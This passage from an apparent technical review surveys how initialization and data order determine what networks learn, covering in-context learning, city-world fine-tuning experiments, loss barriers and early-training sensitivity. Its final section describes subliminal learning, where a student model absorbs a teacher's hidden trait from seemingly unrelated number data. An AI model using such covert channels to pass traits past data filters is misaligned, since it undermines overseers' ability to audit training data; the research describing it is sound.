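The strategies also helped each other. When the researchers randomized the labels so that only in-context learning could work, a new network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training with the hybrid strategy. Second layers from networks trained only for the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they were taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Later ones had apparently become too specialized. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching to data that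 allowed both strategies did not bring in-context learning back.

### What keeps in-context learning

Singh and colleagues captured this competition in a small mathematical model. Let L₁ be the remaining error of in-context learning and L₂ that of the hybrid strategy. The total loss is

(L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α × (overlap between the two strategies)

The last term penalizes using both strategies at once. In-context learning is faster to learn in this model, so L₁ falls first. If μ is greater than zero, a loss of μ × L₂ remains even when L₁ reaches zero, and further training reduces it by building the hybrid strategy. If μ is zero, in-context learning alone removes the loss, and replacing it would not reduce the loss further.

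To learn in context, the real network has to match two different pictures of the same character, which may leave a small error. Singh and colleagues removed this difficulty by making the relevant picture in the context identical to the one the network had to label. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network, but a 12-layer network trained without identical pictures had not fully lost it either.

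Regularization, which penalizes large weights, can also preserve in-context learning. In the 2023 experiments, moderate regularization stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained, but too much brought the decline back. The penalty worked when they applied it to the layers that process the pictures or to the feed-forward layers, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. They take this as evidence that the penalty works by limiting the memorization of labels.

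Other changes mainly delayed the loss of in-context learning. It faded more slowly with more character classes or wider networks. When some characters were moderately more common than others, it appeared later and faded more slowly, but when the distribution was very uneven, it never appeared.

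## A test with 278 pretraining runs

PolyPythias has only ten runs at each model size, too few to test a predictor of a rare outcome. Yang and Park pretrained a much smaller transformer on an artificial world, so they could repeat pretraining with 278 seeds. They then fine-tuned every model on the same new task and looked for differences between the successful models and the rest.

### A world made of cities

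Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built an earlier version of this world from the coordinates of real cities. Yang and Park's version has 5,175 cities. The training data consist of seven kinds of statement. One kind gives the distance between two cities, such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, and others give angles, areas or whether two lines cross. Half of the training examples also introduce temporary places and state their coordinates. The coordinates of the 5,175 cities never appear, so the model can only learn where those cities are from how they relate to each other.

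The transformer has six layers and stores 128 numbers for each token. Pretraining lasts 656,000 steps, and the seed sets both the initialization and the data order.

The fine-tuning task was not part of pretraining. Each question names four cities, and the model must give the signed angle between the line from the first city to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle. Yang and Park divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world. During fine-tuning, all four cities in a question came from the same group. The out-of-distribution test used questions that mixed cities from the two groups.

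A model could answer the first kind of question correctly and fail the second if, for example, its internal map of the Americas were correct but its map of the rest of the world were rotated by 40 degrees. The angle between two lines in Africa would still be right, because both lines would be rotated by the same amount. The angle between a line in Africa and one in South America would be wrong by 40 degrees. To answer both kinds of question, the model needs a single map that covers both groups.

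### Similar losses, different generalization

The final pretraining losses of all 278 runs were within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the cross-group questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 runs (5.4%) reached 0.30, the level that Yang and Park count as good. Another 216 scored 0.205 or less, which they treat as no real generalization. Guessing gives 0.06, and always answering with the most common angle gives 0.10. Models that saw no statements relating the two groups in pretraining scored at most 0.20.

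Even so, the median run answered 89% of new within-group questions correctly. Each cross-group score is the highest the run reached during fine-tuning, which slightly inflates all the scores.

The order of the fine-tuning data also affected the scores, though less than the pretraining seed did. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten different seeds each. Differences between the pretrained models accounted for 74% of the variance in scores. Even a perfect measure of a pretrained model's average score would therefore correlate at only about 0.86 with the score from a single fine-tuning run.

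### Two ways to pick the good runs

Runs with lower pretraining loss tended to generalize better. The correlation was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to −0.31. But the 27 runs with the lowest loss, about a tenth of the total, included 2 of the 15 good runs, compared with about 1.5 expected in a random tenth.

Yang and Park also tried a linear probe, a simple formula that reads information from a model's internal activity without changing its weights. They gave each pretrained model 2,500 questions from the fine-tuning task and recorded its activity at the equals sign, where the answer should begin. They fitted the probe to recover the correct angle from that activity on some of the within-group questions, then scored it on others.

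The 27 runs with the highest probe scores included 7 of the 15 good runs. A random selection of 27 would do that well about once in 2,000 tries. Yang and Park compared about ten measures, which made a chance result like this more likely, but the result remains convincing after correcting for that. Still, 20 of the 27 runs were not good, and eight good runs scored too low to be included.

It isn't clear that the probe is better than the loss. The share of good runs was 19 percentage points higher among runs selected with the probe than among those selected with the loss, but the 95% interval for that difference extends from −4 to 41 points. Across all 278 runs, the probe's correlation with generalization was 0.32, weaker than the loss's. Such a correlation mostly reflects differences among the many poor runs, so it is weak evidence of how well a measure identifies the few good ones.

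The probe's correlation with generalization may have been modest because fine-tuning changes the activity that the probe measured. Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the model's representation of the text (its internal activity after the fifth layer), periodically resetting the penalty's reference point to the model's current state. The correlation rose to 0.64. Many models could no longer learn even the within-group questions well, and accuracy on those questions ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Without the penalty, these models had apparently learned the task by changing their representations.

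### When the ranking forms

To test whether the final stretch of pretraining determines which runs generalize well, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from an earlier checkpoint. They used the point where each run's held-out loss first reached about 0.960. At this loss, the runs' generalization scores still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. These scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores from the end of pretraining.

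That correlation is high, given how much fine-tuning alone can change a score. Fine-tuning the same finished model with two different seeds would give scores that correlate at about 0.74, according to the estimate from the 43 models. So the rest of pretraining seems to have reordered the runs very little.

However, the runs reached the matched loss at very different times. The fastest reached it after 230,000 steps, or 35% of pretraining, while the slowest took nearly all 656,000. For the slowest runs, the matched-loss and final checkpoints were almost the same, which raises the correlation. Yang and Park did not fine-tune any earlier checkpoints, so the ranking might have formed well before the 35% mark.

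Their pictures of the models' internal maps show differences between seeds early in pretraining, and these differences persist. Park likewise reported that in models that learned a single task, representations were essentially fixed after about 15% of training. But a map that settles early doesn't necessarily predict how well the model will fine-tune. Simple summaries of the final maps, such as how many dimensions they spread over, had correlations of at most 0.16 with generalization.

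### Recombining initializations and data orders

To separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order, Yang and Park took ten seeds whose scores ranged from poor to very good. They combined each seed's initialization with every seed's data order, which gave the ten original pairs and 90 new ones. They fully pretrained and then fine-tuned a model for each new pair.

The original scores barely predicted how the new pairs scored. A run's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initialization under the other nine data orders, and 0.02 with the average score of its data order under other initializations. The best original run's initialization averaged 0.15 with other data orders, and that run's data order averaged 0.18 with other initializations.

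The new pairs did about as well as ordinary runs, or slightly worse. Fourteen of the 90 (16%) scored above 0.205, compared with 22% of the 278 runs. Two of the new pairs reached 0.30, and the best scored 0.36, higher than the two runs it came from (0.30 and 0.25).

Yang and Park conclude that a good result depends on the combination. An invented table shows the extreme case:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
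|---|---|---|
| Initialization 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Initialization 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Every row and every column averages 0.25. If we know only the initialization, the score is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.10, and the same is true if we know only the data order. If we know both, we know the score exactly. In general, the score in any cell of such a grid can be written as

score = m + a + b + c

where m is the average of the whole grid, a is the effect of the initialization, b is the effect of the data order and c is whatever depends on the pair. In this table, m is 0.25, a and b are zero, and c is either +0.15 or −0.15. No measurement of the initial weights alone could predict the score, however detailed it was.

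The results from the real grid are much less certain than those from the invented one. Each correlation rests on ten seeds, and Yang and Park give no intervals. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of −0.70 to 0.55 for the initialization and −0.62 to 0.64 for the data order. Initializations could therefore have a moderate effect of their own that this experiment failed to detect.

Like Dodge and colleagues' grid, this one has a single run per cell, so an apparent effect of the combination may be extreme sensitivity to tiny disturbances. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that changing one initial weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced nearly as much variation between runs as all other sources of randomness together. If the city models were that sensitive, even two nearly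 identical initializations could give different scores with the same data order, and searching the initial weights for useful features would be hopeless.

Repeating some runs with identical seeds would show how much of the variation is reproducible. Dufour, Efros and Pérez did this 24 times in a similar experiment on image generators (*The FID Lottery*, 2026). They scored each network by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Small rounding differences in the hardware made the repeated runs' trained weights differ by 5–6% of their overall size. But the standard deviation of their scores was only 0.05, compared with 0.44 when all the seeds varied, so the seeds determined the score almost completely in that setting.

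Dufour and colleagues also trained a larger grid than Yang and Park's. It crossed ten initializations with 15 pairings of data order and the noise these generators add at every training step. The initializations ranked somewhat similarly across pairings. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), where chance would give about 0.07. The initialization with the best average result came first in 5 of the 15 pairings, and the one with the worst came last in 8. The ranking of the pairings hardly carried over from one initialization to another, with an agreement of 0.11 to 0.13, about what chance would give.

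A feature of the initial weights could therefore have some predictive value for these image generators. If initializations carried over equally well in the city world, Yang and Park should have measured a correlation of about 0.55. They measured −0.12, and 0.55 is at the very edge of the interval around that estimate. The two settings may differ, but ten seeds are barely enough to tell.

An experiment with language models also suggests that the combination of initialization and data order matters. In the invented table, the scores vary as much within one row as across the whole table, so changing the data order alone produces the full spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the loss of language models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initialization and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the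 initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order did.

The formula above gives a rough estimate of the pair's share. Varying only the initialization produces variance from a and c, varying only the order produces variance from b and c, and varying both produces variance from all three. Adding the first two variances and subtracting the third leaves the variance from c, which is about 63% of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because each standard deviation comes from only five runs. As before, c also includes any randomness that the seeds don't control.

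Li and colleagues found that initialization and data order had effects of similar size on how their bracket-checking networks behaved on unfamiliar inputs, and that neither affected accuracy on ordinary strings. They didn't estimate how much the behaviour depended on the combination of initialization and data order.

### Giving a model a better map

If the result depends on how an initialization and a data order combine, it makes sense to look for its cause in the model they produce together. Yang and Park therefore edited the representations directly.

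They first gave the model each city's true coordinates. Throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, they converted the coordinates into a list of 128 numbers and added it to the numbers stored for that city at every layer after the first. Average accuracy on the cross-group questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they gave each city the coordinates of another city instead, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement required the correct geometry and not just a consistent label for each city.

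This experiment used slightly different pretraining tasks and settings, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the 278 runs. It shows that a correct map is sufficient for good generalization, but not that the good runs had formed better maps on their own.

To test that, Yang and Park copied the representation of one of the best runs, the teacher, into runs that generalized poorly. They continued pretraining the poor run on ordinary text while adding the following loss, which pulls its fifth-layer activity h towards the teacher's:

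‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²

Here x is the text. They then fine-tuned the run and kept this loss on. In two poor runs, accuracy on the cross-group questions rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.08 to 0.27.

As a control, they trained the same two poor runs to match the teacher's next-token predictions instead of its internal activity. Agreement with the teacher rose from 81% of tokens to 83% and 84%, but accuracy on the cross-group questions stayed at 0.07. Giving the prediction-matching loss five times more weight raised accuracy only to about 0.11 and 0.10. Two models can therefore give very similar answers to the pretraining questions while only one has a representation that supports the new task.

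Copying a representation also helped where later training on the missing data did not. Yang and Park pretrained some models without any statements relating the Americas to the rest of the world, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models reached an accuracy above 0.205. When they added such statements after pretraining, none of 25 further runs exceeded 0.205 either. Copying one from a model pretrained on both groups together raised accuracy to 0.32.

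The poor runs needed the copying loss during fine-tuning to get the full benefit of the teacher's representation. When Yang and Park switched the loss off before fine-tuning, one run fell back to 0.10 and the other reached 0.20 before dropping to 0.13.

Whether better teachers help more also depends on how their quality is measured. Yang and Park copied the representations of 274 runs, one at a time, into the same poor run. Every teacher improved it, and the improvement had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the teacher generalized when fine-tuned with the penalty on changes to its representation. In a smaller experiment with 29 teachers, the correlation with their scores in ordinary fine-tuning was −0.21. The copied representation therefore explains the original spread from 0.07 to 0.50 less well than it explains what a model can learn with little change to its representation.

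In this artificial world, the representation that forms during pretraining best explains whether a run succeeds. It partly predicts the outcome before fine-tuning starts, and changing it changes the outcome. The explanation is incomplete because Yang and Park couldn't identify which property of the representation makes it good. Copying also raised the poor runs to less than 0.30 in most cases, so it may not transfer everything that matters about a good run.

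### Copying representations between Pythia models

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten seeds of Pythia at 160 million and 410 million weights. They taught the models invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They also trained the models to combine the two facts to name the country for 240 people, and tested them on 160 others for whom the models had seen only the separate facts.

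After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on this test ranged across seeds from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones. Copying a strong seed's representation into the weakest of the smaller models raised its average accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that only held the model close to its own original representation reached 0.26.

Using models with 410 million weights, Yang and Park copied representations from each of two teachers into each of two weak models, trying two deep layers and three strengths of the copying loss. In 22 of these 24 settings, every run with a copied representation beat every control run. Copying from a shallower layer added little. They chose the deeper layers and weaker loss after an earlier attempt with shallower layers and a stronger loss did no better than the control, so the method may need similar adjustment for other models.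 Training on the teacher's predictions again had little effect, even when the models agreed on more than 90% of tokens.

The Pythia results show that a useful representation can be moved between language models that differ only in their seed. They don't test the other findings from the city world, including that pretraining loss doesn't identify the good runs and that whether a run is good depends on the particular pair of initialization and data order. Those findings come from one six-layer architecture and one fine-tuning task with 15 good runs. Repeating the grid at the scale of a modern language model would require a hundred complete pretraining runs.

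## How early in training the outcome is fixed

Yang and Park found that later pretraining barely changed the ranking of their runs, but they didn't test checkpoints from roughly the first third of pretraining. A more direct way to find out when an outcome becomes fixed is to copy a partly trained network, keep training the copies separately and compare the results.

### Copying a network and measuring the barrier

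Frankle and colleagues introduced this experiment in the same work that explained why some pruned networks need rewinding. It has four steps:

1. Train a network to step t.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and its own random alterations of the images.
4. Compare the finished networks.

Copies made at step 0 share only their initial weights. If copies made at step 100 reach different outcomes and copies made at step 2,000 reach the same outcome, the outcome became fixed between those two steps.

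To decide whether two finished networks ended up together, researchers measure the loss barrier between them, as Juneja and colleagues did with BERT. If the networks have weights A and B, each point on the straight line between them is a mixture αA + (1 − α)B, with α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the largest rise in loss above what the two ends would lead us to expect:

barrier = max over α of [L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B)]

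Here L is the loss. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero, and researchers then say the networks lie in the same basin, or low-loss region. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error instead of loss and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to produce a barrier. Suppose it has to output the absolute value of x, and it computes

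ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

Network A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, and network B has w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. Both are always right. The table gives the squared error of their mixtures when x is 1 or −1.

| Share of A (α) | w₁ | w₂ | Output (correct answer 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

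The barrier between A and B is 1, because the network halfway between them always outputs zero. But B is A with its two neurons swapped, so there can be a barrier between two networks with the same mechanism.

### The unstable start of training

In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, was stable from the start of training. For the larger image classifiers, averaging the weights of two trained copies that shared only their initial weights produced a network that did no better than random guessing. These classifiers all became stable well before training ended.

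| Network | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | pass 28 through the data | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | pass 18 through the data | 20% | 55% | 24% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could have created this pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 copies for the full length no matter when they were made, and the barriers were the same.

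In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked several other measures over the same period in ResNet-20 networks. The barrier between copies disappeared within two to three passes through the data, and the slopes that serve as features in lazy training changed fastest during those passes.

The features were far from finished when the basin was fixed. Fort and colleagues tested them by switching to lazy training partway through, which froze the features. Features frozen after three or four passes gave about a third of the error that the initial features did. The network needed features from 30 to 90 passes into the 200-pass run to match full training. A network can therefore settle into one basin early and still have much of its internal computation to learn.

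### Changing one weight and nothing else

In these copying experiments, the two copies get different data until the end of training, so they receive thousands of separate disturbances. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used a single disturbance instead. They copied a network at step t, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both on the same batches with the same image alterations. They also made the hardware's computations reproducible and confirmed that two unchanged copies remained identical, so any difference at the end came from the change in weights.

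Kwok and colleagues worked mainly with a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a change of 0.01% relative to the typical size of the initial weights produced a large barrier between the finished copies. They then applied that change to fewer and fewer weights and found that altering a single one was enough. This disturbance is well below the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. Summers and Dinneen had already found that one tiny change to an initial weight makes runs differ, and Kwok and colleagues also showed how quickly that sensitivity fades.

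The effect of small weight changes fades very quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5% of the way through training (about step 125, well within the 500-step warmup), the barriers were much lower. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the initial weight size still produced a barrier.

The direction of the change mattered little at the start of training. Kwok and colleagues tried both random directions and the direction of an ordinary gradient step. The networks tolerated random changes somewhat better, but both kinds led to high barriers. Direction mattered more later in training, so a network that is stable under a new data order may not be stable under every disturbance of the same size.

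Neither the distance between Kwok and colleagues' copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, whereas small differences typically do in chaotic systems, the source of the term "butterfly effect". If a difference of size ε had grown like ε·e^(λt), making it ten times smaller would have delayed the divergence by a fixed number of steps, ln 10/λ. Instead, the curves for different sizes of change were nearly indistinguishable, so measuring the initial weights ten times more precisely would probably do little to improve a forecast of the final ones.

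### How the recipe and pretraining affect stability

Kwok and colleagues also varied the training recipe. Making the warmup ten times longer reduced the barriers, and so did using a shallower, wider network with a similar number of weights. Width and depth changed together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Combining the new shape with the longer warmup reduced the barriers more than either did alone, but changes at step zero still produced barriers. Adam made training less stable than plain SGD. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear, because the paper's main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, while its appendix reports the opposite.

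Pretraining usually made networks much more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-100 dataset, then fine-tuned two copies of it on CIFAR-10. When they changed one copy's weights by 0.001% near the start of fine-tuning, the copies finished 39.4 units apart with no barrier between them. A change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart, still with no barrier. Even the smaller change therefore moved the copies a considerable distance apart, but they stayed in the same basin in both cases.

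Longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT on five language tasks, starting from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two tasks, the copies from the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also made a language model with a billion weights less stable when they fine-tuned it on maths problems. They suggest that a heavily pretrained model may become brittle by overfitting to its pretraining data, but they didn't test this. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs.

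### Weights, basins and mechanisms

Two copies of a network can differ in their weights, basin, predictions or mechanism. A difference in weights is weak evidence of a difference in the other three. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 ended in the same basin, even though the distance between their weights was more than half the distance the network moves during its whole training.

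A barrier is also weak evidence, because reordering the neurons can create one. Suppose a layer computes σ(Wx + b), where σ is the activation function, and the next layer multiplies the result by V. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. If W becomes PW, b becomes Pb and V becomes VPᵀ, the output is

VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) = Vσ(Wx + b)

Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function a network computes. A three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings, according to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022).

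Ainsworth and colleagues looked for ways to reorder neurons that would remove the barrier between networks with different seeds. One of their methods pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data, and a faster one pairs neurons with similar weights. Reordering removed the barrier between two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, but only lowered it on ImageNet. *Mode Combinability* (2023) points out that the original demonstrations needed networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual and a particular kind of normalization, though later work relaxed the normalization requirement.

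Reordering neurons can't remove every barrier, since Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two good solutions that no reordering connects. They conclude that their method's success depends on the solutions that gradient training tends to find. In small networks, the method worked better as training went on. Networks from different seeds may therefore become more alike as they learn, apart from the order of their neurons.

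Kwok and colleagues applied the same weight-matching method to their diverged copies, but it did not reduce the barriers. A better search might have reduced them, but they consider this unlikely because weight matching usually lowers the barrier at least somewhat, even between networks with different initial weights. They also compared the networks' internal activity in a way that doesn't depend on the order of neurons. Activity differed more between copies with higher barriers, and averaging the outputs of two copies gave better accuracy when their activity was less alike. The copies had therefore learned different functions in some respects. The comparison doesn't identify what each copy computed, so we can't tell from it whether they used different mechanisms or variants of one.

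Two networks can share a basin and follow different rules. For example, suppose a model outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂, x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, and the target is their common value. The solutions (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, as does every weighted average of them, so no loss barrier separates them. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. The barriers between McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs were partly related to the rules those runs followed, but in general one cannot infer a network's rule from its basin.

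It is also unsettled how closely copies in the same basin agree in their predictions. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of unpruned networks disagreed on about the same number of images whether the copies were made before or after the network became stable. Fort and colleagues found that copies in the same basin disagreed less than copies in different basins, and even less if they were separated later in training. The two results are hard to compare directly because Fort and colleagues corrected for the disagreement expected from independent errors and used different training settings.

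### Early data with lasting effects

The disturbances so far were small or random. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) changed the early data much more drastically. They looked for an equivalent of critical periods in animals, when poor vision in one eye can permanently impair sight. They trained an image classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, then on sharp ones for a further 160 passes through the data, so every network had equal training on sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as without blur.

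In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 passes but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around pass 30, and little or none when it began late in training. The effect also occurred with Adam, with a constant learning rate and in a network without convolutions, and it was stronger in deeper networks.

Networks recovered quickly from a period of training on upside-down images or scrambled labels. Training on random noise did lasting damage, but less than training on blurred images. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is more harmful because the network learns from it that images have no fine detail, while it learns nothing about images from noise.

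They also measured how strongly each layer's weights affected the output. In ordinary training, the most influential weights were in the middle layers. After early training on blurred images, they were in the top layer, and the middle layers became the most influential again only if the blur ended early enough. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found a similar effect in networks with two inputs. If one input stayed blurred for long enough, the researchers could no longer recover its information from the network's internal activity.

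The early data can therefore change how a network is organized in a way that later training on good data doesn't undo. But these experiments provide little evidence about differences between seeds, because shuffling the data mixes the same kinds of images throughout training and wouldn't produce 40 passes of blurred ones. They also show that when an outcome becomes fixed depends on the size of the disturbance. A classifier may settle into a basin within three passes when only the data order varies, but much larger changes to the data may still affect it for dozens more.

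### Sensitivity later in training

A tiny change to a language model's weights can alter its later predictions even when made well after the start of training. In the preprint *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At step 2,000, they made a copy with slightly different weights (a change of nominal size 10⁻⁵) and continued training both versions on the same batches. After 200 more steps, the two versions disagreed about the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases, although their average losses were nearly equal. On one set of 200 multiple-choice questions, they gave different answers to 28, but both had an accuracy of 56%. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of those answers.

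The pattern recurred in three training runs with different seeds, but the timing varied. The most sensitive checkpoint was at step 2,000 in the first run, 1,500 in the second and 3,500 in the third. The least sensitive was at step 4,000 in the first run and 5,000 in the other two. The response at the most sensitive checkpoint was much weaker in the third run than in the other two.

Much of this variation may come from the size of the training steps. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the learning rate correlated at 0.984 with how much the copies' updates differed at the end, compared with 0.640 for Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score. When they lowered the learning rate and damped the optimizer around the sensitive checkpoints, disagreement at step 2,000 fell from 35.7% to 0.8%, though the model ended with a slightly higher loss.

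Many of the changed predictions were near-ties, where a slight shift can put another token first. Liu and colleagues did not measure barriers or mechanisms, so the copies may have worked in much the same way. They also found that changing Adam's running averages of past gradients had about as much effect as changing the weights. A predictor that uses only a checkpoint's weights is missing part of what determines how the network will develop.

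Another preprint tests whether a checkpoint responds to a disturbance in a repeatable way. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, took 114 checkpoints from 20 runs of a small transformer learning addition modulo 97. He continued each checkpoint with and without a pulse of stronger weight decay, which tripled the decay for 200 steps. Both copies saw the same batches, and the response was the difference in their test losses. He did this three times per checkpoint with new batches each time, then calculated

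reproducibility = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats)

After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 0.1334/(0.1334 + 0.0094) ≈ 0.93 of the variance, so the response depended mostly on the checkpoint. This share fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000. The differences between checkpoints kept growing, but the random differences between repeats grew much faster. Even a perfect measure of the checkpoint would correlate at only about 0.77 with a single response at 1,000 steps, down from 0.97 at 500.

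Truong also measured 15 properties of the weights, internal activity and gradients. Within a run, they helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly, but they did not reliably identify checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. They seemed to improve the matching by 16%, but 30% of control tests with shuffled values did at least as well. An indicator that tracks progress within one run may therefore not mean the same thing in a run from another seed. This part of the study reused some of the runs on which he had developed the method, and the whole study covers only one task and one kind of disturbance.

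### What remains predictable

Given these results, it is unlikely that anyone could predict the exact final weights from the initial weights. If changing one weight by less than a rounding error can send a network to a different basin, a summary of the initial weights can't determine where the network will end up.

Coarser outcomes can still be predictable, because many different sets of weights can produce them. For example, rounding differences changed the weights of Dufour and colleagues' image generators but barely affected their scores. All of Truong's runs reached 100% test accuracy, even though their checkpoints responded differently during training.

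The copying experiment could measure how predictable a mechanism is at each point in training. Suppose mechanism X occurs in 60% of runs, and a researcher copies each network many times at step 500 and trains the copies with different data orders. If on average 90% of a network's copies end with the same mechanism, a predictor measured at step 500 could be correct up to 90% of the time. If the copies of every network split 60 to 40 in favour of X, no measurement at step 500 could predict the mechanism better than always guessing X. Repeating this at later steps would show when the outcome becomes fixed. Frankle, Fort, Kwok and their colleagues compared their copies' weights, losses, predictions or internal activity, but did not identify which mechanism each copy had learned.

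## Tracing a finished mechanism back to its start

Training copies of a checkpoint shows what a partly trained network can still become. Researchers who have only the finished network must work backwards. They can look for traces, which are features of its weights or behaviour that carry information about the start of training. But a trace may have nothing to do with why the network learned its mechanism.

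### Marks that survive training

In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two hidden layers to classify handwritten symbols. Before training, they deliberately marked some networks by setting some of the weights between the hidden layers to zero, so that the rest formed the letter "a" when drawn as a grid. In a network with 512 neurons per layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the data, because most weights had hardly moved. Marked and unmarked networks reached about the same loss.

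In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the loss eventually rose sharply and the letter disappeared. All these networks used plain SGD. Training recipes that erase the effects of initialization scale would probably erase such marks sooner.

Some weights keep their initial direction because training never uses them. A language model's embedding table has one row of weights for each token, and Pythia's also has spare rows that match no token. Weight decay shrinks these rows, but nothing else changes them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared the spare rows of three finished models with the same rows after the first training step. Every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.999999997.

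The check was part of an investigation that uncovered a mistake in the PolyPythias runs. Three of the models with 160 million weights were supposed to differ from the original only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues found that by step 1 all three had the original's initial weights, so these runs can't be used to measure the effect of initialization. The only difference they found was in the optimizer's running averages, which still reflected a gradient from the discarded weights. Even so, the finished models differed from the original about as much as models trained on different data orders did.

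The spare rows identify a model's initial weights almost perfectly, but they explain none of its behaviour. Training can also erase the evidence of a real cause. In He and colleagues' theory of modular addition, a small initial phase gap helps a frequency dominate its neuron. Training then closes the gap, so the finished neuron doesn't show whether the gap started at 0.3 or 1.5 radians.

Other traces do affect a model's outputs. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained transformer already favours some tokens, and that these preferences depend on the seed and remain detectable throughout later training. Its SeedPrints method averages a model's outputs over many inputs, picks out the most favoured tokens or internal dimensions, and tests statistically whether two models started from the same initial weights. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri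 and Takase, 2025) found that models trained on the same data with different seeds can be told apart even by the text they generate. A seed can also set the data order, so these differences may not come from the initial weights.

If one of these methods recovered a model's seed exactly, a researcher with the original code and data could regenerate the initial weights, edit one feature of them and train again. That experiment would be useful, but the seed alone would not show which feature mattered, and repeating the run unchanged would only reproduce the same mechanism.

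### Traits that pass between related models

Shared starting weights can also affect what one model learns from another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment, in which a teacher with a preference for cats continues lists of numbers and a filter removes any other output. A student trained on the numbers sometimes develops the same preference. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, but not when they had independent initializations.

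A simplified version of their argument considers one small training step. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the table of slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

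d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if the inputs are unrelated to cats. If the student starts from different weights, its slopes are different and this guarantee no longer holds.

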